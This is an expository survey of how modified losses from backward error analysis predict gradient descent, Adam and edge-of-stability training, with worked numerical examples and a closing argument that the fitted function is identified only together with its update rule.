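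Networks are much harder to test. Finding where gradient flow goes during one training step requires simulating it with far smaller steps, and Rosca and colleagues used steps of 0.00005. They also tried the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard way of simulating a flow more accurately, but one step of size h was still too inaccurate. Their principal flow takes even more computation because it needs all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at every small step, so they simulated it in full only on very small networks. They also avoided ReLU because of its corners.

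One of these networks had ten hidden units and was trained on five random examples. Over the first few steps, the principal flow stayed closest to gradient descent at all three step sizes tested. Over more steps, it lost accuracy when the sharpness was above 2/h. On a second small network, trained on a breast cancer dataset, the principal flow matched gradient descent much more closely over two steps than the first modified loss did.

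In another test, Rosca and colleagues restarted the flows at every step of a training run so that errors couldn't accumulate. Adding one or two corrections to gradient flow reduced its error, but a large gap remained in both cases. They conclude that explaining the behaviour of networks requires higher orders in h. This is a difficulty for the predictive criterion, because there is usually no modified loss beyond the first correction.

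For larger networks, Rosca and colleagues predicted single numbers instead of the whole path. The gap between one step of gradient descent and gradient flow on L is exactly (h²/2)H∇L, with each entry evaluated at some point along the flow. They trained a digit classifier and an image classifier at ten step sizes from 0.01 to 0.1, and found that the length of H∇L at the start of each step was strongly correlated with the measured size of the gap throughout training. So the first correction indicates when gradient flow will end up far from gradient descent, but comparing lengths doesn't test whether the correction points in the right direction.

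They also predicted how the gradient's component along the sharpest direction changes in one step. If the curvature λ stays constant during the step, each flow multiplies this component by a fixed factor:

| hλ | Gradient flow on L | First modified loss | Principal flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.5 |

On an image classifier with realistic training data, the principal flow predicted this component best. But its factor is 1 − hλ, and Rosca and colleagues show in an appendix that one step of gradient descent on a parabola approximating L gives the same factor. The original loss with the original update rule therefore predicts this component equally well.

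### Where larger steps lead

Barrett and Dherin's experiments on deep networks test consequences of the modified loss rather than the path that training takes. They trained five-layer networks to classify handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept only the networks that fitted the training data perfectly and compared them when each reached its highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients then, and their test accuracy was generally higher. These networks were also more robust when the researchers multiplied every parameter by random noise. The researchers found similar results on gradients and accuracy for a larger network that classified small photographs.

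The timing of the comparison matters because larger steps also speed up training, and gradients shrink as training proceeds. Barrett and Dherin therefore repeated the comparison after a fixed number of steps and after a fixed total time, counting each step as time h. The squared gradient was still smaller relative to the loss for larger steps.

This agrees with the modified loss, but other explanations predict much the same. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where hλ is above 2, so larger steps rule out sharp minima even without a penalty on the gradient. The modified loss doesn't penalize curvature at a minimum, because its penalty is zero there. To predict flatter minima from it, one has to assume that a path through shallower regions ends at a flatter minimum, and Barrett and Dherin note that this can't happen on a surface whose minima are all equally flat.

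They also report that larger networks have smaller gradients, but this is weaker evidence because they measure the average squared entry of the gradient. A larger network could have a smaller average just because the same total is spread over more parameters. They multiply the strength of the penalty by the number of parameters to compensate for the averaging, so the modified loss, L + (h/4)‖∇L‖², has no separate factor for network size.

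### The average over batch orders

Most of these runs used random batches, whereas Barrett and Dherin's theorem covers gradients computed from all the data. Smith and colleagues derived the modified loss for training with batches. Let L₁, …, L_m be the losses on the m batches in one pass, with Hessians H₁, …, H_m, and let L be their average. Starting from x, one pass ends at

x − mh∇L + h² × (sum of H_j∇L_k over all pairs with batch k before batch j) + terms of order (mh)³.

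The sum appears because the earlier steps change the gradient that each later batch produces. If we average over all orders of the batches, each pair comes in either order half the time. The sum then becomes half the sum over all pairs of different batches, which is

½m²H∇L − ½ΣH_k∇L_k.

Gradient flow on L for time mh already produces the first part. The second part, multiplied by h², is a displacement of −(h²/4)∇Σ‖∇L_k‖². Spreading it over the time mh gives gradient flow on

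L + (h/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖².

This describes only the average endpoint. In a single run, the order of the batches changes the endpoint by an amount of order h², the same as the correction. The modified loss can therefore predict a single run worse than L does. For example, let L₁ = x²/2 and L₂ = x, with h = 0.1 and a start at x = 1:

| | x after one pass |
|---|---|
| Step on L₁, then on L₂ | 0.8 |
| Step on L₂, then on L₁ | 0.81 |
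| Average of the two orders | 0.805 |
| Gradient flow on L | 0.8097 |
| Gradient flow on the modified loss | 0.8054 |

The modified loss predicts the average well. But if the run uses L₂ first, gradient flow on L is off by 0.0003, while gradient flow on the modified loss is off by 0.0046.

Smith and colleagues point out that the modified loss can describe an individual run if a second pass uses the same batches in reverse order, because the effects of the order then cancel up to terms of order (mh)³. In the example, the sequence L₁, L₂, L₂, L₁ ends at 0.63. Gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 0.6302 in the same time, and gradient flow on L reaches 0.6375. Normal training shuffles the batches at random, so these effects are not guaranteed to cancel.

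The formula also predicts the effect of batch size. For small batches, most of the penalty comes from differences between the batch gradients, and this part is proportional to h/B, where B is the number of examples in a batch. Doubling both the batch size and the step size should then leave the penalty about the same. Smith and colleagues found that test accuracy stayed about the same when h/B was constant, as long as the batches weren't too large. Practitioners already knew this rule, and other theories of batch noise predict it too.

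A more telling experiment separated the effect of finite steps from that of batch noise. Smith and colleagues took n steps of size h/n on each batch instead of one step of size h. When h is small, this hardly changes the effect of the noise, but it divides the penalty by n. They trained an image classifier for 400 passes over the data and chose the best step size for each n. Test accuracy was 93.5 percent with n = 1 and 88.8 percent with n = 16, although training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates. So on this task, the benefit of large steps came from their finite size and not just from the noise.

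### Adding the penalty by hand

If the penalty explains why larger steps help, then adding it to the loss should let small steps do as well. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network for 6,400 passes with batches of 32. On the original loss, the step size with the best test accuracy was 1/64. They then added the penalty, replacing its h with a separate coefficient c, and varied c with the step size fixed at 1/512. The best value of c was also 1/64.

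This is the closest quantitative agreement in the early experiments, because the theory predicts the penalty's strength as well as its direction. Adding the penalty also removed most of the advantage of large steps. The best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy on the original loss, but the two were equal when the penalty was added.

However, the agreement holds at a step size too large for the derivation, which assumes that mh is small, where m is the number of batches in one pass and h is the step size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so m is about 1,560, and with h = 1/64, mh is about 24. The penalty may therefore capture what matters for test accuracy even where the series it comes from is inaccurate.

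Barrett and Dherin reported a larger benefit from adding their penalty to an image classifier, whose test accuracy rose by more than 12 percent. But they proposed the method for when gradient descent can't supply a strong enough penalty. In their two-parameter model, they made the penalty so strong that matching it with larger steps would have caused gradient descent to diverge. Success with such a strong penalty means that small gradients are useful, which could be true even if ordinary training didn't favour them.

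The same set-up could test the predictive criterion directly. Small-step training on L + (c/4)‖∇L‖² approximates gradient flow on that function, which in theory also approximates training on L with step size c. One could run both kinds of training and compare the parameters after equal amounts of time. Smith and colleagues had nearly the right pair of runs, but they compared accuracies, which can be the same for two networks with very different parameters.

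Rosca and colleagues instead used the correction to choose the step size during training, making it smaller when H∇L is large compared with the gradient. With batches of 8,192 images, a version of this rule reached 50 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while ordinary stochastic gradient descent reached 42 percent. This supports using the length of H∇L as a warning of error, but the rule doesn't need a modified loss.

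### Adam can reverse the penalty

Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. It keeps a running average of the gradient, with a memory set by β, and one of the squared gradient, with a memory set by ρ. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. When steps are small and ε is negligible, every parameter moves at about the same speed, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

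Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the first correction to this motion. When ε is negligible, each parameter moves at a rate of minus the corresponding entry of ∇L̃, divided by the size of the same entry of ∇L, where

L̃ = L + (h/2) × [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × ‖∇L‖₁.

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The two fractions come from Adam's two running averages. While gradients are shrinking, the average of past gradients is larger than the current gradient, which lengthens the steps and acts as a penalty on steep places. The average of past squared gradients is also larger than the current squared gradient, but Adam divides by its square root, which shortens the steps and has the opposite effect.

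At the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the fractions are 19 and 1,999, so the term from the longer memory outweighs the other and L̃ is L − 990h‖∇L‖₁. The correction now favours steep places instead of penalizing them. Cattaneo and colleagues call this anti-regularization, since regularization adds a penalty to discourage solutions that do badly on new data.

The sign changes if β is larger than ρ, or when gradients become very small compared with √ε. Under their general formula, with the common settings and ε = 10⁻⁸, the correction to a parameter's motion becomes a penalty once that parameter's gradient falls below about 10⁻⁵. When all the gradients are far below √ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and penalizes ‖∇L‖² again.

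Cattaneo and colleagues compared the predicted path of the parameters with the actual one in a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained for 100 steps on 10,000 images of digits. The largest difference between any parameter and its predicted value stayed small. But their prediction came from a discrete update rule that approximates Adam without its memory, and they didn't simulate the corrected flow. So the experiment tests how well a rule without memory approximates Adam, but not whether a continuous flow can replace the steps.

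Their other experiments test the direction of the bias. They trained three types of image classifier on CIFAR-10, using all the data at every step. Increasing ρ made the gradients larger and lowered test accuracy, and increasing β had the opposite effect, as the formula predicts. They avoided settings where the loss has large spikes, because a smooth flow is unlikely to describe such runs. They also note that Adam often does better than stochastic gradient descent on transformers, the type of network behind language models, and that their explanation of Adam's effect on accuracy is incomplete.

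Even when the formula is accurate, Adam doesn't perform gradient flow on L̃. Dividing each entry by the size of the original gradient changes the direction of motion, so predicting the path requires both L̃ and this division.

### Results since 2025

Recent work has mostly used modified losses to predict which solution training reaches. Wang, Vaysse and colleagues did this for graph networks, but the drop in test accuracy they reported had more than one possible explanation.

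Arditi and colleagues published much more precise predictions in October 2026. Besides the model with two numbers, they trained networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a 16 × 16 matrix. The target was again the input plus noise. L again has many minima, here every pair of matrices whose product leaves the input unchanged. Only the added term, which penalizes the batch gradients, distinguishes these minima.

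Suppose the noise in coordinate i has variance vᵢ. If the first layer multiplies this coordinate by a, the second has to multiply it by 1/a, and the added term is proportional to a² + vᵢ/a². The term is smallest when a is the fourth root of vᵢ. A coordinate with 16 times the noise variance should therefore have twice the multiplier. The multipliers in the trained networks, averaged over five runs, followed this rule closely.

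This experiment tests the form of the added term but not its strength. L is the same for all these solutions, so a term ten times as strong would have the same minimum. Arditi and colleagues also ran the experiment with weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights and here pulls every multiplier towards 1. The result then depends on the relative strength of the two penalties. For a noise variance of 4, the predicted multiplier is 1.41 without weight decay, 1.31 if the two penalties have equal coefficients, and 1.36 if the gradient term is twice as strong as that. The trained networks matched the predictions at several strengths of weight decay, which is good evidence that the coefficient h/4 is right.

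The same method predicted that only the first and last layers of a three-layer network would depend on the differences in noise, and training confirmed this. It also predicted that writing each layer's departure from the identity as a product of two matrices would make that departure shrink to zero, although the network can still represent the same functions. This happened too, including in networks with ReLU, which the theory doesn't cover. The method was less successful when the inputs and the noise varied most along different directions. In that case the trained matrices differed from the predicted ones, and Arditi and colleagues say they don't yet know in general when the method works.

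These predictions concern where training ends, but in the model with two numbers, a and b, we can also check how fast it gets there. Gradient flow on L keeps a² − b² constant, while the solutions that training reaches have a² = b². With inputs and noise of variance 1 and one example per batch, a training step that starts on the curve of minima reduces a² − b² by a fraction 4h² on average. Gradient flow on the loss with the added term reduces it at the same rate, to leading order. At their step size of 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 1,700 steps.

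But the average change in a and b themselves during that step is zero, because the batch gradients average to zero everywhere on the curve. Gradient flow on L correctly predicts no movement, while gradient flow with the added term starts to move both numbers towards zero. The original loss therefore better predicts the average position after one step, while the loss with the added term better predicts the drift over thousands of steps.

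## What should be predicted once the step size is too large for the series?

When gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the sharpness of a network's loss usually rises to about 2/h and then hovers there while the parameters oscillate. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. For a quadratic loss, the series of corrections already diverges at half that sharpness, and every truncation predicts a smooth approach to the minimum. Gradient flow on a smooth function can't reproduce the oscillation either. Some recent models therefore predict the average position over many steps instead of each position, and others predict the midpoint of two successive positions and the gap between them.

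### How the sharpness stays near 2/h

On a parabola with curvature above 2/h, the oscillation grows forever, but in a network something stops the growth. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows an image classifier trained with h = 0.01, for which 2/h is 200. The sharpness reaches 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the growing oscillations push the loss up. Then the sharpness drops below 200, the oscillations shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reaches 200, and the parameters oscillate in two directions. The loss still falls over the long run. Why the sharpness keeps rising remains unexplained.

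The drop in sharpness comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Let c be the centre of the oscillation, u the unit vector along the sharpest direction, and S the sharpness at c. At the point c + au, the gradient is approximately

∇L(c) + aSu + ½a²∇S.

The second term changes sign with a and drives the oscillation. The third term is the same on both sides of the centre, so its effect builds up over many steps and moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. Its strength grows with the square of the oscillation's amplitude.

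Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions a very simple loss with this mechanism. With particular numbers filled in, it is

L(x, y) = yx²/2 − 0.01y.

This is a valley whose floor is the line x = 0. The floor slopes gently down towards larger y, and the sharpness on it is y, so the valley narrows as training makes progress. With h = 0.5, the threshold 2/h is at y = 4. One step of gradient descent is

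x → (1 − y/2)x and y → y + 0.005 − x²/4.

At y = 4, the first rule flips the sign of x. If x is 0.141, then x²/4 is 0.005 and y doesn't move. Gradient descent started at (0.141, 4) therefore alternates forever between that point and (−0.141, 4). Gradient flow from the same start drops to the valley floor and follows it, and y reaches about 9 in the time of 1,000 steps. The first modified loss predicts almost the same, because all the corrections are zero on the valley floor.

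In this example, runs that start near the two-step cycle slowly spiral away from it, whereas in networks the fluctuations tend to die down. Berthier adds a term in x³ to reproduce this damping.

### Predicting the average path

Cohen and colleagues average the gradient over many steps. The term proportional to a cancels, and the term in a² remains. The result is a differential equation for the centre c, which they call the central flow:

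dc/dt = −[∇L(c) + ½∇⟨H(c), Σ⟩].

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the oscillations. Its diagonal entries give the average squared swing of each parameter, and the other entries describe how pairs of parameters swing together. ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of the two matrices. We hold Σ fixed while taking the gradient, so the extra term pushes the centre towards lower curvature in the directions of oscillation.

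Nobody has to measure Σ from the run. Cohen and colleagues require that it let no eigenvalue of the Hessian rise above 2/h, that it contain oscillations only in directions where the curvature equals 2/h, and that it be a possible covariance matrix, so that no variance is negative. These conditions determine Σ uniquely. If one direction is at the edge and gradient flow would raise its curvature, the variance of the oscillation is

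σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖².

When we put this back into the equation, the extra term cancels exactly the part of −∇L that would increase the sharpness. The central flow is gradient flow on the stated loss, confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/h. Inside the region, Σ is zero and the motion is ordinary gradient flow. At the boundary, the flow moves along the boundary unless −∇L points back inside, in which case it returns to the interior.

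In the valley example, the central flow moves along the floor until y = 4 and stops there. The formula gives σ² = 0.02, the square of 0.141, so both the average position and the size of the swings match the cycle. The central flow also predicts the average loss during training, which is L(c) plus 1/h times the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. Here the prediction is −0.04 + 0.04 = 0, and the loss is zero at both points of the cycle.

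The loss at the centre can never rise under the central flow, though the recorded training loss often does. The recorded loss is higher because the parameters are on the sides of the valley.

### How accurate the central flow is

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting points on six kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers. The tasks were small, with the image networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 and the others on sorting short lists of numbers. In the results, reported mostly as curves, the central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow moved much farther from it. The predicted variances also matched the measured ones, even when three directions oscillated at once.

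Just after the sharpness reaches 2/h, gradient flow briefly predicts training better than the central flow does, because the central flow starts to limit the sharpness immediately, whereas real training does so only after the swings have grown. A comparison over the next few steps could therefore favour gradient flow, even on a run where a longer comparison clearly favours the central flow.

The central flow is less accurate at larger step sizes, with ReLU, after large spikes in the loss, and when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, instead of squared error. It covers only training on all the data, and Cohen and colleagues say it isn't clear that training with random batches oscillates around any deterministic flow.

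Another failure shows up in one dimension. *Rod Flow* analyses losses of the form Sx²/2 − Qx⁴/4, and we can take

L(x) = 5x²/2 − x⁴/4

with h = 0.5. At x = 1 the slope is 4, so the next step goes to −1, and from there back to 1. Nearby runs settle into this cycle. Its centre is x = 0, where the curvature is 5, but the central flow doesn't allow a sharpness above 4. The actual oscillation can persist around such a sharp point because the loss curves less away from the centre. The central flow misses this because it uses derivatives only up to the third.

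Cohen and colleagues found the opposite error in a two-class image classifier. The sharpness midway between the steps stayed noticeably below 2/h, and the central flow predicted the wrong amount of oscillation. This can be corrected when there is one oscillating direction, but the correction requires the exact shape of the loss along that direction.

### Why the central flow leaves out the first correction

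The central flow uses ordinary gradient flow below the edge, although the first modified loss is more accurate there. Cohen and colleagues checked how much this matters by training a convolutional network with h = 0.01. Before the sharpness reached 2/h, gradient flow on the modified loss was visibly closer to gradient descent than gradient flow on L, which was already close. Afterward, both moved far from gradient descent, but the central flow did not. They conclude that most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow comes from the oscillations, and they leave out the correction for simplicity. They add that the correction might matter more with momentum, which strengthens it.

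This result is about the total distance over a run, so it doesn't contradict Barrett and Dherin's theorem, which is about the error of one small step. But it means that describing the early steps more accurately may contribute little to predicting the whole run.

The same work offers another explanation for why adding the penalty by hand helps. Suppose we train with step size h on L + (τ/4)‖∇L‖² to imitate a larger step size τ. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − hλ − hτλ²/2, so the oscillations start to grow at a lower curvature than without the penalty. With h = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the threshold falls from 200 to about 78, and the sharpness of a real network levelled off near that value. The penalized runs may do better on new data because they stay in flatter regions.

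Such experiments would then be weaker evidence that the modified loss describes ordinary training. The imitation also isn't exact, since training on L with a step size of 0.04 would hold the sharpness near 50. But this test used all the data at every step, so we can't tell from it how much the effect contributed to Smith and colleagues' results with small batches.

### Tracking the size of the oscillation

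The central flow sets the size of the oscillation instantly from the current position. Two models from 2026 let it evolve separately.

*Rod Flow* treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod. The difference between them reverses direction at almost every step, so no smooth equation can follow it. But if we multiply the half-difference δ by its own transpose, the signs cancel and the resulting matrix δδᵀ can change smoothly. Rod flow has two variables, the centre c and a matrix Σ that stands for δδᵀ. With g₊ and g₋ for the gradients at the two ends of the rod, its equations are

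dc/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋) + a backward-error correction

dΣ/dt = (h/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − (2/h)Σ.

The correction is usable here because the centre moves smoothly even when the individual positions don't.

In the paper's tests on three networks of about 6,000 to 490,000 parameters, rod flow and the central flow both stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. It was much faster, taking 17 milliseconds per update against 296 for the central flow when four directions were at the edge. However, all the flows started only after at least 20,000 steps of gradient descent, when the oscillations had become regular, and they ran for only 4,000 steps.

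*Edge Flow* shows why the late start mattered. When rod flow starts from the beginning of training, its sharpness drifts past 2/h, as it does under gradient flow. Before the sharpness reaches 2/h, the gradients at the two ends of the rod are almost equal, so Σ mostly reflects ordinary downhill movement. Σ then doesn't grow exponentially when the sharpness crosses the threshold, whereas a real oscillation would.

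Edge flow replaces the matrix with a direction u and a half-length a:

dc/dt = −½[∇L(c + au) + ∇L(c − au)]

du/dt = 2[H(c)u − (uᵀH(c)u)u]

da/dt = (S(c) − 2/h)a.

The second equation turns u towards the sharpest direction. The third makes the swings grow when the sharpness is above 2/h and shrink when it is below. Because the swings take time to grow and shrink, the sharpness first overshoots 2/h and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude. The same happens in gradient descent, but the central flow can't reproduce this behaviour.

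The edge-flow experiments used convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, each with two loss functions and 1,000 images. Edge flow tracked the loss and the sharpness in all six cases. For the one network on which the paper also ran the central flow, the two flows stayed closer to each other in parameter space than either did to gradient descent. They share an error larger than the difference between them, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that both are right. The paper doesn't identify the source of this shared error. Part of it may arise because both flows replace finite steps with continuous motion in the flatter directions and omit the usual correction for doing so.

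Solving the edge-flow equations more accurately can make the prediction worse. In a small network, simulating each training step with eight short steps removed the spike in the loss that gradient descent shows at the onset. Using a single step kept the spike and came closer to the real frequency of the oscillations. At h = 0.4, gradient descent diverged, but edge flow with four short steps per training step remained stable. Some of the behavior at the edge therefore comes from the finite steps themselves, even when the model includes the oscillation.

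The timing of the onset can depend on rounding error as well as on the loss and the step size. In a continuous model, the swings decay almost to zero while the sharpness is below 2/h, and then take a long time to grow back. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) found that in actual training, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ keep the swings from becoming that small. Regis and Chewi had to add a minimum swing to rod flow to get the timing right. *Edge Flow* uses a similar minimum and finds that a larger one reduces the overshoot without changing the later oscillations.

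### A function of two successive positions

The same paper by Regis and Chewi derives both rod flow and the central flow from one function. They credit this function, the edge coupling, to Litman. It takes two positions, w and w′:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2h).

Setting its two gradients to zero gives

- ∇L(w) − (w − w′)/h = 0, so w′ = w − h∇L(w)
- ∇L(w′) + (w − w′)/h = 0, so w = w′ − h∇L(w′)

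The first line means that a gradient descent step from w lands on w′, and the second that a step from w′ lands back on w. If w = w′, the point is a stationary point of the loss. Otherwise the two points form a two-step cycle. The critical points of L itself include only the stationary points, not the cycles.

To get the flows, Regis and Chewi rewrite half of A in terms of the centre c and the half-difference δ:

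Ψ(c, δ) = ½[L(c + δ) + L(c − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/h.

For L = 5x²/2 − x⁴/4 with h = 0.5 and c = 0, this is δ²/2 − δ⁴/4. It has a maximum at δ = 1, which is the cycle between 1 and −1. If we move c instead, the same point is a minimum. Regis and Chewi show that stable cycles always have this form when the Hessians at the two ends are equal. They therefore let c move downhill on Ψ and δ move uphill:

dc/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋) and dδ/dt = ½(g₊ − g₋) − (2/h)δ.

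In this new version of rod flow, only the difference between the two gradients makes δ grow, so the ordinary downhill movement no longer hides the oscillation. The flow therefore follows gradient descent through the onset of the oscillation.

For the central flow, they replace L near the centre with its quadratic approximation. With one sharp direction and swings of variance σ², Ψ becomes

L(c) + ½(S(c) − 2/h)σ².

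We choose σ² to make this as large as possible. If the sharpness is below 2/h, the best choice is σ² = 0, which gives L(c). If it is above 2/h, we can make the value as large as we like. The maximum is therefore a function of c alone, equal to L where the sharpness is at most 2/h and infinite elsewhere. The central flow is descent on that function. When the sharpness is exactly 2/h, every σ² gives the same value, so Regis and Chewi choose the σ² that keeps the sharpness from rising as c moves. This is the same σ² that Cohen and colleagues found. The central flow fails on the one-dimensional example, where rod flow doesn't, because the quadratic approximation discards the x⁴ term.

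The method also extends to optimizers with momentum. For heavy-ball momentum, scaled so that it doesn't lengthen the steps on a constant slope, the sharpness threshold is (2/h)(1 + β)/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, this is 19 times the threshold for plain gradient descent. Regis and Chewi also derive flows for Adam.

### Three time scales

The two flows differ in how much they average over. Berthier separates the time scales by writing the loss as a steep valley plus a small slope of size ε along its floor. The oscillation across the valley reverses at every step. The sharpness and the size of the swings affect each other over a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and movement along the floor takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. In the valley example, ε is 0.01, and we can see how the times change if we make it smaller:

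| Event | Steps with ε = 0.01 | Steps with ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| x changes sign | 1 | 1 |
| A small disturbance of the cycle goes around once | 89 | 889 |
| y rises by 1 along the valley floor | 200 | 20,000 |

Rod flow and edge flow average over only the sign changes. The central flow also averages over the slower interaction between sharpness and the size of the oscillations, so it describes only the movement along the valley floor.

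Berthier finds that the central flow is the limit of gradient descent as ε goes to zero with h fixed. The fluctuations around it shrink like √ε. Berthier uses this limit instead of the usual one, in which h goes to zero, because with tiny steps the sharpness would never reach 2/h. He compares terms of equal size without proving that the rest is negligible, and he assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/h. He notes that this assumption fails for some losses one can construct.

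### The resolution decides which function fits

Suppose we know only that the centre of the oscillation in the valley example is at (0, 4). If x is swinging by 0.05 to each side, y rises by 0.0044 in the next step. If x is swinging by 0.2, y falls by 0.005. No function of the centre alone can predict both. To predict the change in y, we also need the size of the swings, as in rod flow, which uses a function Ψ(c, δ) of the centre c and the swing δ. Even then, the motion is downhill in c and uphill in δ, so it isn't gradient flow on Ψ.

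Over thousands of steps, predicting the centre of the swings can be enough. If y stays near 4, the squared swings must average 0.02, whatever their size at a given moment. The central flow then predicts the path using only L and a limit on the sharpness. The central flow counts as a single function if infinite values are allowed, but no smooth, finite function matches it exactly.

The predictive criterion therefore needs a time resolution as well as a measure of error, and changing the resolution can change which kind of object predicts best. With small steps, backward error analysis adds a penalty on steep places to the loss, and this penalty depends on the step size. At the edge of stability, the best long-run description among these flows uses the stated loss, and the step size determines only how sharp a region training can enter.

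## Does the best fit pick out a function, or only a function paired with an update rule?

Rod flow and the central flow are hard to build and only approximate, but the stated loss L and the rule "subtract h times the gradient" together predict every position in full-batch training exactly, apart from rounding, because the training code performs the same calculation. The prediction is just as accurate at the edge of stability, or when a step crosses a crease in a ReLU network's loss, and it involves no series that could diverge.

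The most serious objection to using the predictive criterion to find a hidden objective is that we need a modified loss only if "following a function" means moving by gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin start from that meaning, so they treat each step as a departure from the gradient-flow path and use the modified loss to account for it. If following a function means taking gradient steps of size h, there is no departure to account for.

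Gradient descent also allows fewer rival functions than gradient flow does. If a step of size h goes from x to x′, then ∇F(x) = (x − x′)/h. Runs from every starting point in a connected region therefore determine F up to a constant, so we can't add the waves that left every prediction of gradient flow unchanged. This requires knowing h, because the positions alone determine only the product hF, up to a constant. For example, steps of size 0.25 on x² are identical to steps of size 0.5 on x²/2.

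### Several exact fits to one parabola

For L = x²/2 and h = 0.5, each step halves x. We can ask which parabola cx²/2 reproduces the halving under different laws of motion:

| Law of motion | Factor per step | Curvature c | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 − 0.5c | 1 | Exact |
| Gradient flow | e^(−0.5c) | 1.386 | Exact |
| Implicit gradient descent | 1/(1 + 0.5c) | 2 | Exact |
| Gradient flow, first modified loss | e^(−0.5c) | 1.25 | Approximate (factor 0.535) |

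Implicit gradient descent uses the gradient at the point where the step ends, x′ = x − h∇F(x′), so each step requires solving an equation for x′. *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (2026) presents the ordinary step and the implicit step as the forward and backward Euler discretizations of the same gradient flow. On a parabola, the slope is smaller at the end of the step than at the start, so the function must be steeper for the implicit step to move as far as the ordinary one.

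No measure of error can rank the three exact fits, and more runs wouldn't help, because each pair of function and update rule halves x from every starting point. The data constrain the function and the update rule only as a pair.

The functions can differ in shape as well as in scale. If L also has a shallow direction with curvature 0.1, the steep direction is 10 times as curved as the shallow one under gradient descent, 13.5 times under gradient flow and 19 times under the implicit rule. These differences disappear as the steps shrink. At h = 0.01, the three curvatures for x²/2 are 1, 1.005 and 1.010.

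Under other update rules, the best-fitting function can look nothing like L. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative and has no step size. Applied to |x|³, it halves x at every step. Gradient ascent on −x²/2 with step size 1/2 also halves x at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as ascent on −L takes the same steps as descent on L. Observing the person in more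 situations doesn't remove the ambiguity, and they argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't either.

### Gradient descent as the proximal-point method

The implicit fit isn't special to parabolas. From a point x, the proximal-point method on a function F moves to the point z that minimizes

F(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2h).

The first term favours low values of F, and the second favours points close to x. Where F is smooth, setting the gradient to zero gives the implicit step. The minimum value, as a function of x, is called the Moreau envelope of F. Drusvyatskiy (2017) notes in *The proximal point method revisited* that the gradient of the envelope at x is (x − z)/h, so a proximal step on F is also an ordinary gradient step on its envelope.

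To describe gradient descent on L in this way, we need a function F whose envelope is L. Hurault, Chambolle and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent plug-and-play with proximal denoiser and unconstrained regularization parameter*, give a formula. In the notation used here, if z = x − h∇L(x) is the point where the step from x lands, then

F(z) = L(x) − (h/2)‖∇L(x)‖².

Suppose every curvature of L stays below 1/h by some fixed margin. Steps from different points then land on different points, so the formula gives F a single value at each landing point. Now start at x and consider moving to the landing point of some other point y. If we expand the square, the quantity that the proximal step minimizes becomes

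L(y) + ∇L(y)·(x − y) + ‖x − y‖²/(2h).

This equals L(x) at y = x and is larger at any other y, because a function with curvature below 1/h can't rise above its tangent plane at y by as much as ‖x − y‖²/(2h). The minimum is therefore at the landing point of x, and its value is L(x). So each gradient step on L is exactly a proximal step on F, and L is the Moreau envelope of F.

F is also the end-of-step value of Fₜ, the changing function that reproduced each step as straight-line motion. For the parabola, the three exact curvatures are Fₜ's curvature at the start of the step (1), its average over the step (1.386) and its value at the end (2).

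For small h, F is L + (h/2)‖∇L‖² plus terms of order h², so it penalizes steep places twice as strongly as Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, where the coefficient is h/4. If the update rule is gradient descent, the function is L itself, with no penalty. If each step uses a weighted average of the gradients at its two ends, the coefficient can be anything from 0 to h/2, depending on the weights. The coefficient h/4 therefore depends on the choice of gradient flow as much as on anything in training.

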